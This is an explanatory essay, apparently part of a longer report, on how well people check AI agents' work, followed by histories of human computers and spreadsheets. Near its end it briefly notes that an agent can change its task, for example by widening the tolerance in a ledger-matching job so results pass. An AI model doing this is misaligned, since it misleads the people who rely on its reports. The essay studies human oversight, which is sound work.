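The worker can also check the AI's work and redo by hand any job found to be faulty. Checking with effort s, between 0 and 1, lowers the worker's payoff by s and catches a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's mistakes, where α is the worker's reliability as a checker. Redoing a faulty job turns a certain failure into a 75% chance of success, which is worth 0.75 × (8 + 6) = 10.5, minus 2.5 for the work, or 8. Since the AI fails 35% of the time, catching every mistake would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per job.

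The first bit of checking returns 2.8 × 2α, or 5.6α, per unit of effort, where α is the checker's reliability. It is worth doing only if that return exceeds 1, which requires a reliability above about 0.18. A worker with a reliability of 0.1 would get back only 0.56 per unit, and so delegates the job without checking it. That worker gains 1.1 compared with working by hand, while the employer loses 1.85.

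A strong checker with a reliability of 2 keeps adding effort until the next bit brings in only what it costs, which happens when 11.2/(1 + 4s)² = 1, at an effort of about 0.59. This catches 70% of the mistakes. For the employer, catching all of them would be worth 0.35 × (0.75 × 26 − 0.3 × 2.5), or about 6.56, so the employer's payoff is 4.9 + 0.70 × 6.56 − 0.3 × 0.59, or about 9.3. The same calculation gives these results for other workers:

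| Reliability as a checker | Effort spent checking | Mistakes caught | Worker's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 15% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 70% | 4.5 | 9.3 |

The worker with a reliability of 0.25 does check, but the employer is still worse off than before the AI was available. The employer breaks even only at a reliability of about 0.37.

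In this example, checking increases gradually with reliability, but faster workers change their behaviour abruptly. Someone with an efficiency of 0.8 gets a payoff of 3.5 by hand and 3.1 from unchecked AI, so delegating makes sense only if checking adds at least 0.4, which happens at a reliability of about 0.35. Just below this threshold, the worker does every job by hand, and just above it, the worker delegates every job and checks each one with an effort of 0.75. The worker has no reason to delegate only some jobs, because at a given level of checking, each delegated job changes the payoff by the same amount. The change becomes gradual if Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises ever faster with the share of work delegated.

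At the jump, the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 7.0, so a worker who gets slightly better at checking can become slightly less valuable. A better AI can lower the payoff by more. If the AI gets 70% of jobs right instead of 65%, a fast worker who checks badly switches from working carefully by hand to delegating without checking, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

All of these workers know exactly how reliable the AI is, but Huang and colleagues also consider workers who overestimate its reliability. In the example above, a worker with an efficiency and a reliability of 0.5 who believed the AI was right 90% of the time would stop checking, and the employer would get 4.9 instead of 7.3.

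Huang and colleagues chose the numbers to make these effects visible, so the thresholds aren't estimates for any real office. The model also leaves out false alarms, since its workers never reject a correct answer. The paper shows how a firm could fit the model to data, using records of a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician fully matched the experts' diagnoses in 45% of cases alone and 39% with AI, while the AI alone did so in 37%. Each case took 117 seconds with AI and 173 without. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's mistakes, but the difference between the AI alone and the clinician with AI is a single case.

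### What helps people notice mistakes

A checker's reliability also depends on what information they are shown. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 162 Americans to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers contained plausible errors that the researchers had asked the AI to produce. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three paragraphs a search program ranked most relevant, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

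| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the rows above them and the 30% error rate. People who read the explanations missed more than half of the mistakes. This isn't visible in overall accuracy, where the explanations seemed almost as good as the article and nearly twice as fast, and the differences weren't statistically significant. People who read the paragraphs had the opposite problem and rejected more correct answers. For an accountant this is usually the less serious error, since a second look settles it.

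These catch rates matter for the twenty-step job discussed earlier. It came out right 88% of the time if each of four checks caught 80% of bad work, but would come out right about 69% of the time if each caught 40%.

The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. The result is therefore weak evidence against using an AI reviewer that tries to find faults, but it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's defence of its own work. The participants were members of the public with little interest in the data, and professionals might be more suspicious. Irons and colleagues suggest testing explanations that argue both for and against an answer.

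### Accepting the answer without thinking it through

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool, such as a calculator, as part of one's own reasoning. In three experiments, people solved seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. The answer is five cents, but ten comes to mind first.

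Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o that had been secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71% right when its answer was correct and 32% right when it was wrong, although they consulted it only about half the time. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%.

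The 80% figure makes the chatbot look more harmful than it was, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway. Suppose 100 people consult it on a puzzle it gets wrong, and they would otherwise have done as well as the group without it. About 80 accept its answer, but 54 would have been wrong on their own, so it misleads roughly 26. The others who accept its answer miss a mistake they would probably have made themselves, which is still a problem for anyone relying on them to check the chatbot's work.

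People in these experiments could question the chatbot, unlike those in Bansal and colleagues' 2021 experiment who became less accurate after receiving one-way advice. Being able to ask questions is therefore not enough protection, at least against a chatbot instructed to give a particular wrong answer. Participants may also have known that ChatGPT usually solves such puzzles, in which case trusting it was reasonable, even though the experimenters had made it unreliable. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be rational.

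Their second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. This lowered their scores, but there was no reliable sign that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. The third experiment paid some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. They still followed most of the wrong advice, but they rejected 42% of it, compared with 20% in the group without these incentives, and accepted slightly more of the correct advice. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and few jobs provide feedback so quickly. For example, an accountant may not hear about a faulty reconciliation until the audit.

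Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the work as evidence for a third mode of human thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. The results don't require that theory, because people who trust a source too much and would rather not work through a puzzle would behave in much the same way.

Someone checking an AI's work also has to admit when there is no good answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which access to an AI made people less likely to say they didn't know, even though its advice was nearly always wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. In the ledger job, "unexplained" is sometimes the correct description of an entry. An accountant who accepts a plausible reason for such an entry makes the accounts worse, because nobody will investigate it further.

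### Whether people become suspicious at all

Participants in the CSIRO experiment knew their job was to find mistakes, but most people who consult an AI are trying to do something else, such as book a flight or treat a rash. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital. It distinguishes between suspecting that an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. For example, an accountant might suspect an entry is wrong but not have time to check it, check it against the wrong ledger, or find the mistake and still submit the report because the deadline has passed.

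Each failure needs a different remedy. A warning can help only people who weren't already suspicious, and a link to the source can help only those willing to check. Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review measured reliance, but only six focused on checking and two on suspicion. When an intervention fails, researchers often can't tell which step went wrong.

General warnings seem to do little. In one study, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as those who didn't see it. People relied less on wrong answers when these came with sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail helped people catch its mistakes in three kinds of task. This suggests that knowing the failure modes discussed in the previous section helps even people who learned them from someone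 else. Blanchard and colleagues caution that the evidence on such targeted cues is limited and that few of the studies involved an organisation's real chatbot.

Most people say they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did so at least some of the time, for instance by comparing the output with other online sources. Other surveys sound much less reassuring. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that most employees admitted they didn't fact-check AI results before using them at work. Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey by Resume Now, which sells an AI résumé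 builder, in which 35% of workers said they reviewed AI output rarely or only occasionally.

These results may not conflict. Someone who checks one answer in ten could truthfully tell the first survey that they check some of the time and the last that they check only occasionally. None of the surveys measured whether the checks found anything. In the CSIRO experiment, people who read the AI's explanation would probably have said they had checked the answer, but they missed most of the mistakes. Kelley and colleagues also describe one moment in the spread of AI, and habits may have changed since.

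### Invented cases in court

Outside the laboratory, some lawyers have cited court cases that don't exist, even though the conditions for checking are very good. A lawyer knows how to check whether a case exists, can usually do it in a few minutes, and risks a career by not doing it.

Some lawyers still don't check AI output well enough to know what to trust. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for being dishonest about four invented cases in a lawsuit against the city, and for other violations. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 AI errors in one lawyer's filings. These lawyers probably knew enough to look up a case, but they either failed to check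 or ignored what they found.

A Delaware case shows that several people can be responsible for a document that none of them checks. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The local lawyer said the brief had arrived at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

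Opposing lawyers have a much stronger reason to look for mistakes. In New York, a judge ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations and ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Most offices have nobody in that role, and no opponent profits from finding mistakes in the accountant's ledger script, for example.

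Such cases don't show how often lawyers fail to check, because lawyers who find an invented case and remove it don't make the news. They also involve the mistake that is easiest to prove, which is citing a case that doesn't exist. A brief can also cite a real case that doesn't support the argument, or one that a higher court has since overruled. These errors probably go unnoticed more often, because catching them requires someone to read the case and know the law.

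### Whether human review is a formality

A sceptic could conclude that a human reviewer often adds little beyond formal approval. People tend to accept what the AI gives them and grow more confident as they do. They rarely learn about the mistakes they missed. When their employer bears most of the damage, skipping the check may even be rational for them. As agents produce more, reviewers have less time for each piece of work. A firm that relies on such reviewers may be worse off than one with none, because it will believe the work has been checked.

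This is a strong argument against assuming that work is safe because a person checks it at the end. But it doesn't show that people can't check well. In the CSIRO experiment, people caught about twice as many mistakes when shown the relevant paragraphs as when shown the AI's explanation, so a firm could improve its checking by changing what reviewers see. For example, an agent that has matched two ledgers could show each pair of invoices side by side instead of explaining why they match.

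Incentives also help, but mainly people who can already check. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a reward of 0.2 for each unit of checking effort raises the employer's payoff from 5.8 to 6.2, after the cost of the reward, for the worker with a reliability of 0.25. The worker with a reliability of 0.1 still wouldn't check. If the employer instead gave that worker a larger bonus for success, by transferring 1 from its own benefit to the worker's, the worker would still delegate without checking and the employer's payoff would fall from 4.9 to 4.25. Training that raised the worker's reliability to 0.5 would increase the employer's payoff to 7.3, before the cost of the training.

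An employer that pays for checking needs to know that it happened. It can plant mistakes in the work and count how many the reviewer catches. This is a better measure than time spent on a page, since a reviewer can leave a page open without reading it. If an accountant finds four of ten planted errors, they are probably missing about six in ten real ones too, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot. The test also gives reviewers feedback that their ordinary work doesn't.

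People can also focus their checks where mistakes are likely. Suppose a report has 1,000 entries, of which 20 are wrong, and the accountant has time to check 100. A random sample would contain two errors on average. If 15 of the errors are among the 100 entries dated around the end of the month, checking those would find up to 15. But this method would fail if the next version of the agent handled dates correctly and started to misread currencies. The accountant could therefore check 80 entries from the risky group and 20 at random from the rest. The random checks will seldom turn up a mistake in any one month, but a year of them covers 240 entries, enough to reveal a new problem that affects several entries in every hundred.

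### Judging work one could not do

Many people use AI for work they couldn't have done themselves, so they can't check it by redoing it and may not understand how it was done. *Supervising AI* (Neely, 2026) describes a consultant who spent five hours with Claude Code turning her method for mapping workflows into an agent. She couldn't fully understand the code. When Claude reported an error they had both missed, she was pleased at first, but an hour later she began to wonder how many others there were.

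Neely's solution was to have Claude draw a picture of what it had built and to question anything that looked wrong, such as why one workflow ranked above another. Each question revealed a decision Claude had made for her. She compares this to questioning an expert witness about the conclusion instead of the method, and says it is slow and gives no certainty.

It works only if the person knows enough to find a result odd, as the consultant knew her clients' workflows and the accountant knows the ledgers. Asking the AI to explain itself also carries a risk, since a fluent explanation made people in the CSIRO experiment less likely to notice mistakes. It is safer to ask questions whose answers the person can check elsewhere. If the accountant asks why the balances differ by $4,000, "currency rounding" is hard to assess, but they can look up a list of three invoice numbers.

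Some tests don't require anyone to know the right answer. The accountant can swap the two ledgers and run the script again, and the same pairs should come out. Adding a new invoice with a unique number to both ledgers should create one more pair and leave the unmatched list as it was. If either test fails, something is wrong with the script, even if the accountant can't tell what. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Passing both tests doesn't prove that the script is correct, because a script that consistently misreads dates could still pass.

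A restaurant owner who has an AI translate the menu into a language that nobody there reads cannot check the translation directly. A second AI can translate it back, but it may repeat the first one's mistake about an ingredient. The owner could pay someone who knows the language to check the whole menu, or only the dishes that contain nuts or shellfish, where a mistake could put a customer in hospital. The owner's skill is knowing which lines could be dangerous and that someone else has to judge them.

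## What happened to human computers

Long before AI, some organisations needed more calculation than one person could do or check. From the eighteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, often for an observatory, an army or an insurance company. Someone also had to divide up the work, write instructions for it and find the mistakes, and those tasks remained after the job of calculating disappeared.

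### Dividing up the arithmetic

In the 1760s a navigator could find a ship's longitude from the distance between the moon and a star, but the calculation took over four hours. Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, cut this to about half an hour by publishing predicted distances in the *Nautical Almanac*, which first appeared in 1767. According to the historian Mary Croarken, writing in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (2007), between four and nine computers at a time, many of them clergymen or schoolteachers, produced it at home from written rules. A single entry could require twelve look-ups in other tables and fourteen arithmetical operations, and one wrong digit could shift a ship's calculated position by 60 miles.

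Maskelyne assigned two people to each month. The "computer" calculated the moon's position for noon each day, and the "anti-computer" calculated it for midnight. A third person, the comparer, merged the two lists, looked for errors, and sent the corrected positions back for the next stage. Nobody specialised in one part of the arithmetic, so each computer had to be able to do all of it.

Revolutionary France had adopted decimal units, including for angles, and needed new mathematical tables to go with them. Gaspard de Prony, who became head of the national land survey in 1791, had read Adam Smith's account of a pin factory and decided to divide the work of calculating logarithms in the same way. His account, *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, describes three groups. Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators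 turned these into numbers and supplied the top row of each sheet. Seventy or eighty workers, most of whom did not know what the numbers meant, filled in the other 99 rows, doing 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day.

Square numbers show how addition alone can produce a table. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each difference is 2 more than the last. A worker who receives the starting numbers 1, 3 and 2 can add 3 to 1 to get 4, add 2 to 3 to get 5, add 5 to 4 to get 9, and continue without knowing what a square is. Logarithms need more levels of differences, and the last level stays constant only for a while, so the experienced calculators had to keep supplying new starting numbers.

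Prony probably exaggerated the size of the workforce. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, examined the pay records and concluded that there were probably never more than 20 to 25 computers. Peaucelle (2012), in *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française*, counts eight mathematicians and fifteen computers. That is about two computers for every mathematician, whereas Prony's figures imply about six, so a much larger share of the staff prepared the work than his account suggests.

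The last big project of this kind, the Mathematical Tables Project, began in New York in 1938 as work relief for the unemployed. Its funding rules required labour-intensive methods, and in 1940 it still had more than 300 computers, half of them using pencil and paper, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Before computers, there were these humans*. Few had finished high school. Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics but couldn't find an academic job, planned calculations they could carry out. She also ran lunch-hour classes that took willing workers from elementary arithmetic to calculus and beyond, according to The New Atlantis's review of a history of human computers by David Alan Grier.

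### Finding the mistakes

The regularity that allows people to build a table by addition also helps them find an error without redoing the table. Suppose someone lists the first six squares but writes 17 instead of 16:

| Entry | First difference (from the entry above) | Second difference (change in the first difference) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | |
| 4 | 3 | |
| 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 17 | 8 | 3 |
| 25 | 8 | 0 |
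| 36 | 11 | 3 |

The second differences should all be 2, but they are 2, 3, 0 and 3. Each one equals the first of three neighbouring entries, minus twice the middle one, plus the last. An entry that is 1 too high therefore raises a second difference by 1 when it is first or last, and lowers it by 2 when it is in the middle. The 0 is 2 too low and comes from 9, 17 and 25, so the 17 must be 1 too high, and the checker can correct it to 16 without squaring anything.

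Maskelyne's comparers used the same method to check the moon's positions. The differences between successive positions change smoothly when the list is correct, so an error by either computer would show up as a jump.

The method fails when the mistake is regular. The list 1, 4, 10, 19, 31 has a constant second difference of 3, so it looks smooth, but the last three numbers aren't squares. A worker who received the wrong starting numbers could produce such a list without adding incorrectly. Maskelyne's comparers guarded against systematic errors by calculating some values themselves.

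Another safeguard was to have two people do the same calculation, as Prony did throughout. This catches errors only if they work independently and make different mistakes. In 1770 a comparer noticed that two of Maskelyne's computers, Joseph Keach and Reuben Robbins, had submitted suspiciously similar tables. They lived in London, went to the same coffee house and had been copying from each other. Maskelyne fired them and afterwards tried to give each month's calculations to two people who lived far apart.

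Even computers who didn't copy sometimes made the same mistake. The science writer Dionysius Lardner collected examples in *The Calculating Engine* (1834), an article about the mathematician Charles Babbage's plan for a machine to produce tables. Two people working separately on a star catalogue got the same wrong position for the star χ Cephei, and the man who checked the catalogue missed the error. The astronomer Francis Baily suspected the position was wrong and recalculated it, but at first got the same wrong answer. Prony, too, sometimes received identical wrong results from three or more computers.

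Lardner was promoting Babbage's machine, so he had a reason to emphasize human error, and he doesn't say how often such coincidences happened. But Baily had published the χ Cephei case himself, including his own mistake. People who follow the same rules may go wrong at the same awkward step, much as AI reviewers can miss the same errors as the agents they check. Lardner thought double calculation was most reliable when the two people used different methods.

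Agreement between printed tables was even weaker evidence. Lardner reports that thirteen sets of logarithm tables published in London between 1633 and 1822 contained the same six errors, as did six sets from elsewhere in Europe and one printed in Chinese. The errors came from a Dutch book of 1628, which later publishers had evidently copied, directly or indirectly. Comparing these tables would not have revealed the errors.

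Human computers also tended to make particular kinds of mistakes. Of nineteen errors in another set of tables, eighteen involved carrying a digit from one column to the next. One missed carry made the next five entries wrong too. A checker who knew this could have concentrated on the carries.

In Prony's project, checking seems to have taken longer than calculating. According to Peaucelle, the workers filled in the large tables between August 1794 and March 1795, and the office then calculated them a second time to find and correct errors, finishing in early 1798. Roegel dates the calculation to between 1793 and 1796, so the exact split between calculating and checking is uncertain. Nobody published the full tables. Prony blamed the collapse of France's paper money, among other things, but Peaucelle argues that he left out his own failure to ensure that the figures were good enough.

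Later organisers tried to build checks into the calculation. Grier (2001), in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, compares Blanch's methods to bookkeeping, in which two totals must agree. Mary Clem, who worked at a statistics laboratory in Iowa and had only a high school education, invented "zero checks", quantities that equal zero if the work is right. Her example suggests that people can become good at checking through experience, without formal training in the theory.

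### The people in the middle

Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors tended to come from the workers he considered least intelligent. Babbage concluded that a machine could do their job. Swade recounts in *Automatic Computation* that Babbage had already wished for such a machine in 1821, when he and the astronomer John Herschel compared the work of two human computers and found so many disagreements that he wished a steam engine had done the calculations.

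In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, the historian Daston (2017) thinks that Prony's middle group deserves more attention. These "algebraicists" turned a difficult formula into thousands of steps so simple that someone could follow them without understanding the whole. Daston calls this ability "analytical intelligence", sees it as a rehearsal for computer programming, and argues that people later used it to organise human computers and machines together in observatories, railways and insurance companies.

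According to Roegel, Prony's middle group also checked the sheets the workers returned. Because the same people specified the work and verified it, they are the closest counterpart in this history to someone directing an AI agent. The roles may have been less separate than Prony described, since Roegel thinks some people belonged to both the first group and the second.

Calculating machines increased the demand for this kind of work. Reliable ones came into wide use from the 1870s, and the *Nautical Almanac* adopted them around 1930, under its superintendent Leslie Comrie. Before that, Comrie could tell one experienced man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive pages ready for the printer four or five months later. With machines, six or seven people shared the job and needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing the work took 20% to 30% of the whole calculation.

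The savings took time to arrive. Comrie proposed leasing a punched-card machine for one set of moon tables. Including cards, electricity and wages for the women who would punch the numbers and run the machine, the cost came to £607, compared with £500 a year by the old method. Comrie later said the new methods were at least 20% cheaper overall, but by then the *Almanac* was a year behind schedule. These figures come from letters in which Comrie was asking for money or explaining delays, so he had reason to stress how much preparation the machines required.

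The machines were also tiring to use. A 1931 study of French railway clerks counted sixteen steps in each calculation and found that the operator had to check the machine and the figures continuously. The railway's head of accounting thought nobody should punch cards for more than six and a half hours a day, or more than fourteen days in a row each month. Daston concludes that calculating machines increased the strain on people's attention, although their inventors had promised to relieve it. The machines were accurate by the 1920s, but the result still depended on someone entering the right numbers in the right order.

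The whole system depended on the operators' skill and attention, but the work was badly paid. The *Almanac* replaced what Comrie called "old-time highly-paid computers", who often worked at home, with cheaper junior staff, including unmarried women who had passed an exam in mathematics and other subjects. Employers could pay women less because women had few other job openings.

### From computing to programming

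During the Second World War, nearly 200 women calculated the paths of artillery shells for the US Army at the University of Pennsylvania. In 1945 six of them became the first programmers of ENIAC, an electronic computer built there to do the same calculations. They had no programming language or manual, so they studied the machine's wiring diagrams and set up each problem with cables and switches. They already knew how to break a shell's path into small arithmetic steps, and ENIAC needed its instructions in that form.

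Other computers never got this chance. According to The New Atlantis, John Brainerd, who ran the ENIAC project, wanted highly skilled people and didn't think the Mathematical Tables Project's staff were suitable. The mathematician Adele Goldstine trained a separate team of women instead. Blanch's workers had spent years following instructions like those a machine would need, but others had written the instructions.

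Dorothy Vaughan, a former mathematics teacher, led a segregated group of Black women computers at the Langley laboratory in Virginia from 1949. When the laboratory became part of NASA in 1958, it closed the segregated office, and Vaughan and many of her colleagues joined a new division that worked with electronic computers. She became an expert in the programming language FORTRAN. She also applied for another management post but never got one.

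When two large American computing groups completed their own electronic machines in the early 1950s, their human computers moved to other jobs. Grier says some operated the machines and others checked programs by redoing the calculations by hand. The second job was pure verification, but it can't have lasted long, because the machines soon produced far more than anyone could recalculate.

Some people struggled to adapt even to desk calculators. In the 1930s, the Daniels brothers were the only staff trusted to proofread the *Nautical Almanac*'s tables, but Comrie considered them too set in their habits to use the machines. They were still valuable as checkers, so being unable to use the new tool didn't immediately make their expertise worthless.

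Nobody knows how many human computers became programmers. Most left no record of their lives, and historians are more likely to write about the ones who succeeded. Many had treated the job as temporary. Edwin Dunkin, who started as a computer at the Greenwich observatory at seventeen, later became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. But Elizabeth Webb Wilson, who calculated artillery tables during the First World War, couldn't find another computing job afterward and became a schoolteacher, decades before electronic machines could have replaced her.

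The occupation ended quickly once it began to shrink. At Los Alamos, where scientists developed the atomic bomb, the physicist Richard Feynman arranged a race between human computers and punched-card machines. The people kept up for two days and fell behind on the third, when they grew tired. IBM began selling its first electronic computer for scientific work in 1952, and by the 1960s machines did nearly all large calculations. Two veterans of the Mathematical Tables Project edited the human computers' last major work, the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, which remained a top-selling scientific book for almost 35 years.

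### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like the calculating machines in Comrie's office, AI agents make the work itself cheaper but leave people to prepare and check it. Comrie's experience suggests that an employer may not save any money until it has reorganised the job. Some human computers' careers also fit Autor and Thompson's warning that new expertise often benefits different workers from those who had the old expertise.

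The comparison fails because a calculator doesn't choose its own steps. People had to write Comrie's hundred sets of instructions and program ENIAC. Human computers who became programmers moved into work that the machines couldn't do. An AI agent given a goal, such as matching two ledgers, can work out the steps and carry them out, so it takes on the work of Prony's second group as well as the third. That leaves people with the mathematicians' task of deciding what to calculate and the comparer's task of judging the result.

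Judging the result is also harder with an agent. When a working calculating machine gave a wrong answer, the error came from the numbers or the instructions, and someone could check both. An agent can receive correct numbers and clear instructions and still change the task, for example by widening the tolerance in the ledger job. Many errors in mathematical tables also show up because they break a regular pattern. Ledgers are less regular, and a decision such as writing off a debt has no such pattern.

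People worked alongside calculating machines for about ninety years, from the 1870s to the 1960s. That period is a poor guide to how long people will direct AI agents, because a desk calculator did one operation at a time and needed a person between operations. Electronic computers could follow a list of instructions unaided, and human computers lasted only about twenty years after ENIAC.

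## What spreadsheets did to clerks, accountants and analysts

Accountants fared better than human computers when a machine took over their arithmetic. The electronic spreadsheet went on sale in 1979, and by 2000 the United States had many more accountants. CFO Brew's *The death of accounting has been greatly exaggerated* (2025) reports that Mark Koziel, who heads the AICPA, a professional body for American accountants, listed spreadsheets among the inventions that pundits had wrongly expected to put accountants out of business. Bookkeeping clerks fared worse. Spreadsheets also let millions of people build financial calculations, which few of them tested.

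### What VisiCalc made cheap

A spreadsheet used to be a sheet of paper on which an accountant set out a company's costs and revenues, typically with a row for each item and a column for each month. In Goldstein's *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, Allen Sneider, an accountant in Boston in the 1970s, says that one small change could take a day because he had to erase a number and redo every total that depended on it.

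Dan Bricklin was watching a professor do sums on a blackboard at Harvard Business School when he imagined a board that would update the other numbers when one changed. He and Bob Frankston turned the idea into VisiCalc, a $99 program for the Apple II computer. AB magazine's *Fintech's footprint* dates its launch to 17 October 1979. Frankston says that they had modest hopes until they let finance people try it, and that programmers were unimpressed. Sneider became the first registered owner.

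In VisiCalc, a cell could hold a formula that referred to other cells, so changing one number automatically updated every result that depended on it. Suppose a company sells 1,000 lamps a month at $20 each, pays $12 for each lamp and spends $5,000 a month on rent. Its monthly profit is $3,000. If the accountant changes the price to $18, the spreadsheet recalculates the profit as $1,000. On paper, changing every price in a two-year plan for ten products would mean hundreds of new calculations.

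Before VisiCalc, large computers could already print tables like a spreadsheet's. But *The Spreadsheet* (Winograd, 1996) explains that earlier financial software kept the program separate from the data, which kept programmers separate from accountants. VisiCalc let accountants write the calculations themselves, and an AI agent can now write the formulas for them.

Faster recalculation also changed what people asked for. Goldstein reports that businesses began asking accountants what would happen if they hired more people, charged less or borrowed money. Each answer had once taken a day's work and now took seconds. Accountants spent less time adding and more time choosing assumptions and interpreting results. Hill expects a similar change in AI evaluation, with people running many more checks when each one costs less.

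### What the employment figures show

*Worried AI will take your job?* (Turner, 2023) quotes the most popular evidence for this story, which comes from the bank Morgan Stanley. The bank compares American employment in 1987, the year it gives for the introduction of Microsoft Excel, with employment in 2000. The last column of the table below shows the official figures for 2000 from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2001).

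| Occupation | 1987, Morgan Stanley | 2000, Morgan Stanley | 2000, published in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | about 2 million | just above 1.5 million | 1.72 million |
| Accountants and auditors | about 1.3 million | about 1.5 million | 1.59 million |
| Management analysts and financial managers | about 0.6 million | about 1.5 million | 0.78 million financial managers (analysts not listed) |

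Morgan Stanley's numbers for 1987 match official data from the time, but its numbers for 2000 don't. According to the figures published in 2001, the number of clerks fell by 14% rather than about a quarter, and accountants rose by 27% rather than 15%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later sorted its data for 2000 to 2002 into new job categories as well as the old ones, which may explain the difference. If so, part of the change in Morgan Stanley's figures comes from relabelling jobs.

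Both versions show fewer clerks and more accountants, but neither shows that spreadsheets caused the change. The American workforce grew by 20% between 1987 and 2000, and the number of accountants grew only slightly faster. The number of financial managers rose by 70%, but the number of managers and executives of all kinds rose by 48%, so much of that growth probably had little to do with spreadsheets.

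The timing also makes it harder to attribute the loss of clerks' jobs to spreadsheets. Spreadsheets spread rapidly during the 1980s, yet the number of clerks rose slightly, from 1.97 million in 1983 to 2 million in 1987. Firms may have needed several years to reorganise their work, as Comrie's office did with calculating machines. Other office software was changing clerical work too. The number of secretaries fell by a third between 1983 and 2000, although few of them worked mainly on the calculations that spreadsheets automated. A stronger test would compare similar firms that adopted spreadsheets at different times.

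The totals also can't show whether clerks became accountants. More than 90% of the clerks were women, and women made up nearly all of the net increase in accountants between 1983 and 2000, about 475,000 out of 487,000. Some may have been former clerks, but they could equally have been graduates who had never done bookkeeping. Turner points out that growth in other professions is little comfort to a bookkeeper who can't enter them.

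Bookkeeping hasn't disappeared. Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* counts 1.24 million clerks in 2014 and 1.17 million in 2024, 45 years after VisiCalc's release.

### Why two kinds of clerk fared differently

Autor and Thompson try to explain why automation raises pay in some jobs and lowers it in others. They compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who keep track of a company's stock. Both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over, but what happened next was very different:

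| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks employed | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay, after inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Computers took over the accounting clerks' easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with problems that required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as working out prices, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. According to Autor and Thompson, when a job loses its easier tasks, it pays more and fewer people qualify for it. The opposite happens when it loses its expert tasks.

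In their model, expertise runs from 0 to 1, and workers are spread evenly across that range. Workers can do any task up to their own level, and they must be able to do every task in the job that machines can't. Suppose the hardest task in a job is at 0.8, so a fifth of workers qualify. If machines can do tasks up to 0.3, and later up to 0.7, the same fifth still qualify. They spend less time on easy work and produce more, so their pay can rise. Once machines reach 0.8, anyone can do what remains, so newcomers enter the job and pay falls. Automation can therefore benefit the people in a job for years before it hurts them.

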